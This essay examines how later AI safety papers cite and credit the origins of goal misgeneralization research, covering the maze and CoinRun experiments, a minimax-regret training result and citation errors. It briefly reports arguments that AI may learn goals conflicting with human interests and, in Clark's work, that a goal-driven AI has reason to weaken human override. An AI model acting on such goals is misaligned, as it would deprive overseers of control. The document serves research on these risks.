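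Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that advanced AI systems may learn goals that conflict with human interests. They posted it in 2022, but later papers date it to 2024, when it appeared at a conference. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to correct an agent in the academic team's maze. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without acting in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) combines theory and experiments. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argued that an AI with a settled goal has a reason to weaken people's power to override it.

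The table shows whom each work credits where it explains goal misgeneralization. For Bengio and colleagues, that means the executive summary.

| Work | The concept | CoinRun | Inner alignment | Forum posts on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | Both 2022 papers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Nait El Barj and Sautory | ICML paper, with "Shah et al." for a broader definition | ICML paper | Uses the term without a source | None |
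| Bengio and colleagues | DeepMind paper | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | Both 2022 papers, and a 2018 blog post by Christiano | ICML paper | No source | Hubinger and Barnett (2019) |
| Clark | ICML paper first, then DeepMind paper | Not mentioned | "Risks from Learned Optimization" | None |

### Who gets the concept

Four of the five later papers try to credit both groups. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann do this most clearly. They cite both papers for the definition, the ICML paper for the keys and chests example, and DeepMind's paper for the example of InstructGPT's answers about crime. They call the InstructGPT example speculative, which is fair given the doubts about how people had rated its answers. Barnett, who thought of the keys and chests, isn't mentioned there.

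Bengio and colleagues cite only DeepMind's paper for goal misgeneralization. They may have chosen it because their summary introduces the problem with the words "Even if we specify our goals perfectly", which is almost that paper's title. At least one of them knew of the ICML paper, because Mindermann, a co-author, had already cited it with Ngo and Chan. The summary also describes a mismatch in the AI's "internal representation of its goal". Neither 2022 definition requires a goal inside the network, so a reader who knows the DeepMind paper only from this citation will expect a stronger claim than it makes.

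Clark favoured the academic team, writing that it "demonstrated" goal misgeneralization and that Shah and colleagues "supply companion demonstrations". "Companion" suggests that the two papers were halves of one project. That is partly fair, since Shah advised the academic team, but it understates the importance of DeepMind's separate definition and its examples outside reinforcement learning.

### What happened to the older ideas

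Later papers use the 2019 vocabulary more often than they cite its sources. Nait El Barj and Sautory attributed the distinction between inner and outer alignment to "researchers", and called goal misgeneralization a type of inner alignment failure. They gave no citation for either term. They used "inner alignment" in the broad sense, which the academic team had avoided.

In discussing goal misgeneralization, Clark cited only one work with forum roots, "Risks from Learned Optimization". Clark treated mesa-optimization as a separate way for a system to end up with the wrong goal, which is the ICML paper's view rather than DeepMind's.

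Later papers more often left out where the experiment designs came from. Nait El Barj and Sautory based their whole study on the maze in which the cheese stays near the upper right corner. They paused training two thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, some of the agent's routes. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location could not be told apart. GPT-4 then compared pairs of routes through mazes with the cheese in other places, and its preferences supplied the reward for the rest of training. The agents did better in the test for seven of the sizes the researchers tried for the region where the cheese could appear during training, but not when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place. Hubinger came up with the idea of making an agent choose between a place and an object, but Nait El Barj and Sautory credit the maze only to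 the academic team.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has the fullest credits of the five. An appendix describes each of its three environments and ends each description with a note headed "Origin". Hubinger gets the idea of a navigation task with a location as the proxy, Barnett gets the idea of making keys scarce in training and plentiful afterward, and the academic team gets the first implementations. This is a good model for other papers, because it separates thinking of an experiment from building it. (One note does mix up the academic team's second maze. It has the agent training on a yellow gem and then preferring a yellow line, but in the 2022 version the agent trained on the line and preferred the gem.)

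The same paper also credits Christiano, whom the 2022 history of the problem had missed. According to the minimax-regret team, he distinguished two kinds of generalization failure in a February 2018 blog post. In a benign failure the agent stops behaving capably, and in a malign one it capably pursues an unintended objective. This distinction is central to goal misgeneralization, and the post is more than a year older than either of the works that the academic team called "perhaps the first" to make it. If the minimax-regret team's description is accurate, Christiano has a better claim to the distinction than Hubinger and colleagues or Mikulik.

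### Which definition the minimax-regret team used

The main result of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares two training objectives. The first is to get the average score within some margin of the best possible. If the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy is no larger than that margin, training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and does badly on the true goal. The second is to minimize worst-case regret. If training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent will score within ε of the best possible on the true goal, whatever mix of the same levels it meets later.

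If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, ignoring the cheese lowers an agent's average score by at most 0.01. When training minimizes worst-case regret, an adversary chooses the mazes, and it can raise that share from 1% to 100% by choosing only mazes where the agent fails.

To prove this, the team had to define pursuing the wrong goal, and it did not use either of the 2022 definitions as written. It described the true goal R and the proxy R̃ as reward functions. A level distinguishes them by more than C if some policy optimal for R̃ falls short of the best possible score on R by more than C. The misgeneralizing agent in the proof is optimal for R̃ on every level and picks one of these bad policies wherever one exists.

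This definition is closer to the ICML paper's than to DeepMind's, since it compares reward functions and requires a low score on the true one. But it drops the ICML paper's comparison between agents and devices, so it doesn't require choosing priors. It also lacks DeepMind's requirement that someone could quickly tune the system to do the intended task. Instead, it counts an agent as competent because the agent is optimal for the proxy.

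That makes the mathematics much easier, but the choice of proxy matters more. For example, a proxy that rewards reaching the cheese only when it is in the corner agrees with the true goal on all the usual training mazes. In any other maze it gives no reward, so every policy is optimal for it, including wandering at random. An agent that had lost its skills would then fit the definition.

The team avoided this in its experiments by choosing a sensible proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, and measuring how well the agents achieved it. Agents that did badly on the true goal did well on the proxy, which is good evidence that they had kept their skills.

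The experiments also help to compare the maze with CoinRun, because the minimax-regret team scattered the cheese over the whole of its own maze in a small share of levels. Ordinary training kept producing the failure until about 10% of mazes had the cheese in a random place, compared with the 2% of levels that had greatly improved the CoinRun agent. The corner does seem to be a more stubborn proxy than the end of a CoinRun level, although the two games differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. (The team wrote that 2% "prevents" the failure in CoinRun. That is too strong, because the agents continued to improve with higher percentages.)

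### One paper under several names

Later citations have added to the confusion that began with DeepMind's "Koch et al." and "Di Langosco et al." The minimax-regret team and Clark cite "Langosco et al." (2022) and list the five authors in the proceedings. Nait El Barj and Sautory cite "Langosco et al." (2023) and list six authors, including Orseau. The date probably comes from a later arXiv version, since only the arXiv byline includes him. But they also called the problem "a type of robustness failure", the proceedings abstract's wording, so they may have read one version and cited another.

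These differences affect citation counts. Matching references by title combines the variants but leaves out the 2021 preprint. Matching by arXiv number includes the preprint but misses references that give only the proceedings, as the minimax-regret paper's does. A count for "Langosco et al., 2022" alone is therefore likely to be too low, and can't fairly be compared with the count for DeepMind's paper, which has kept its title and first author.

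DeepMind's paper has lost a citation in a way that is harder to correct. Nait El Barj and Sautory credited "Shah et al." with a broader definition that applies to any learning system, and with examples from across deep learning. This describes DeepMind's paper, but their reference list gives an article called "An exploration of goal misgeneralization" by A. Shah, B. Johnson and C. Patel. The entry is probably a mistake, and no index could correct it automatically, because the title, co-authors and place of publication are all different.

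### Why the forum posts are missing

Authors might leave out forum posts because they prefer to cite the nearest peer-reviewed source, or because they don't know that the posts exist.

Clark openly followed the first policy. *The Veto Variable* sorts its evidence by whether it passed peer review, relies mainly on the work that did, and flags two forum essays on other subjects. It places the ICML paper in the peer-reviewed group and DeepMind's paper and "Risks from Learned Optimization" in the other, which may be why it calls DeepMind's results "companion demonstrations". But this is weak evidence about how other researchers work, because Clark put the manuscript through 45 rounds of review by panels of language models and adopted some of their wording. The models may also have influenced the choice of sources.

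Bengio and colleagues don't fit the policy, because their summary cites DeepMind's preprint even though a peer-reviewed paper was available. It would explain more to say that authors cite whatever looks like a paper, reviewed or not. "Risks from Learned Optimization" came out both as a preprint and as forum posts, and people still cite it. Mikulik's "2-D Robustness" was only a forum post, and none of the five works mentions it when explaining the concept.

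Writers may also fail to credit earlier work because they don't know about it. Clark learned only after finishing the manuscript that stories by E. M. Forster and Isaac Asimov had anticipated its picture of people kept safe but no longer in control, and said so in the acknowledgements. Nait El Barj and Sautory may not have known Hubinger's maze post, but they could easily have found it, because the ICML paper cites it when introducing the maze. They did cite Hubinger's overview of proposals for building safe AI, which began as a forum post and is also a preprint.

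However, ignorance probably doesn't explain why Ngo, Chan and Mindermann left out the history. Ngo had written on the Alignment Forum himself, and the paper cites earlier informal writing by him and by Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher. They may have thought a two-line definition didn't need a history. The minimax-regret team also knew the posts, and David Krueger had co-written the ICML paper that cites them. But the team cited the posts only in the appendix, where it explained the origin of each environment.

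To test whether custom or ignorance better explains the missing citations, someone could compare authors who had clearly read the posts, for example because they had commented on them, with authors who had no known contact with the forums. Custom would be the better explanation if both groups left the posts out about equally often, and ignorance would be if mainly the second group did. The comparison should include only papers that use the maze or the keys, since those have an obvious reason to cite Hubinger or Barnett.

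Referee reports could also help, because some conferences publish them with the authors' replies. If a referee pointed out one of the posts and the authors still didn't cite it, they must have known about it. Asking the authors would be simpler, though they may not remember why they left it out.
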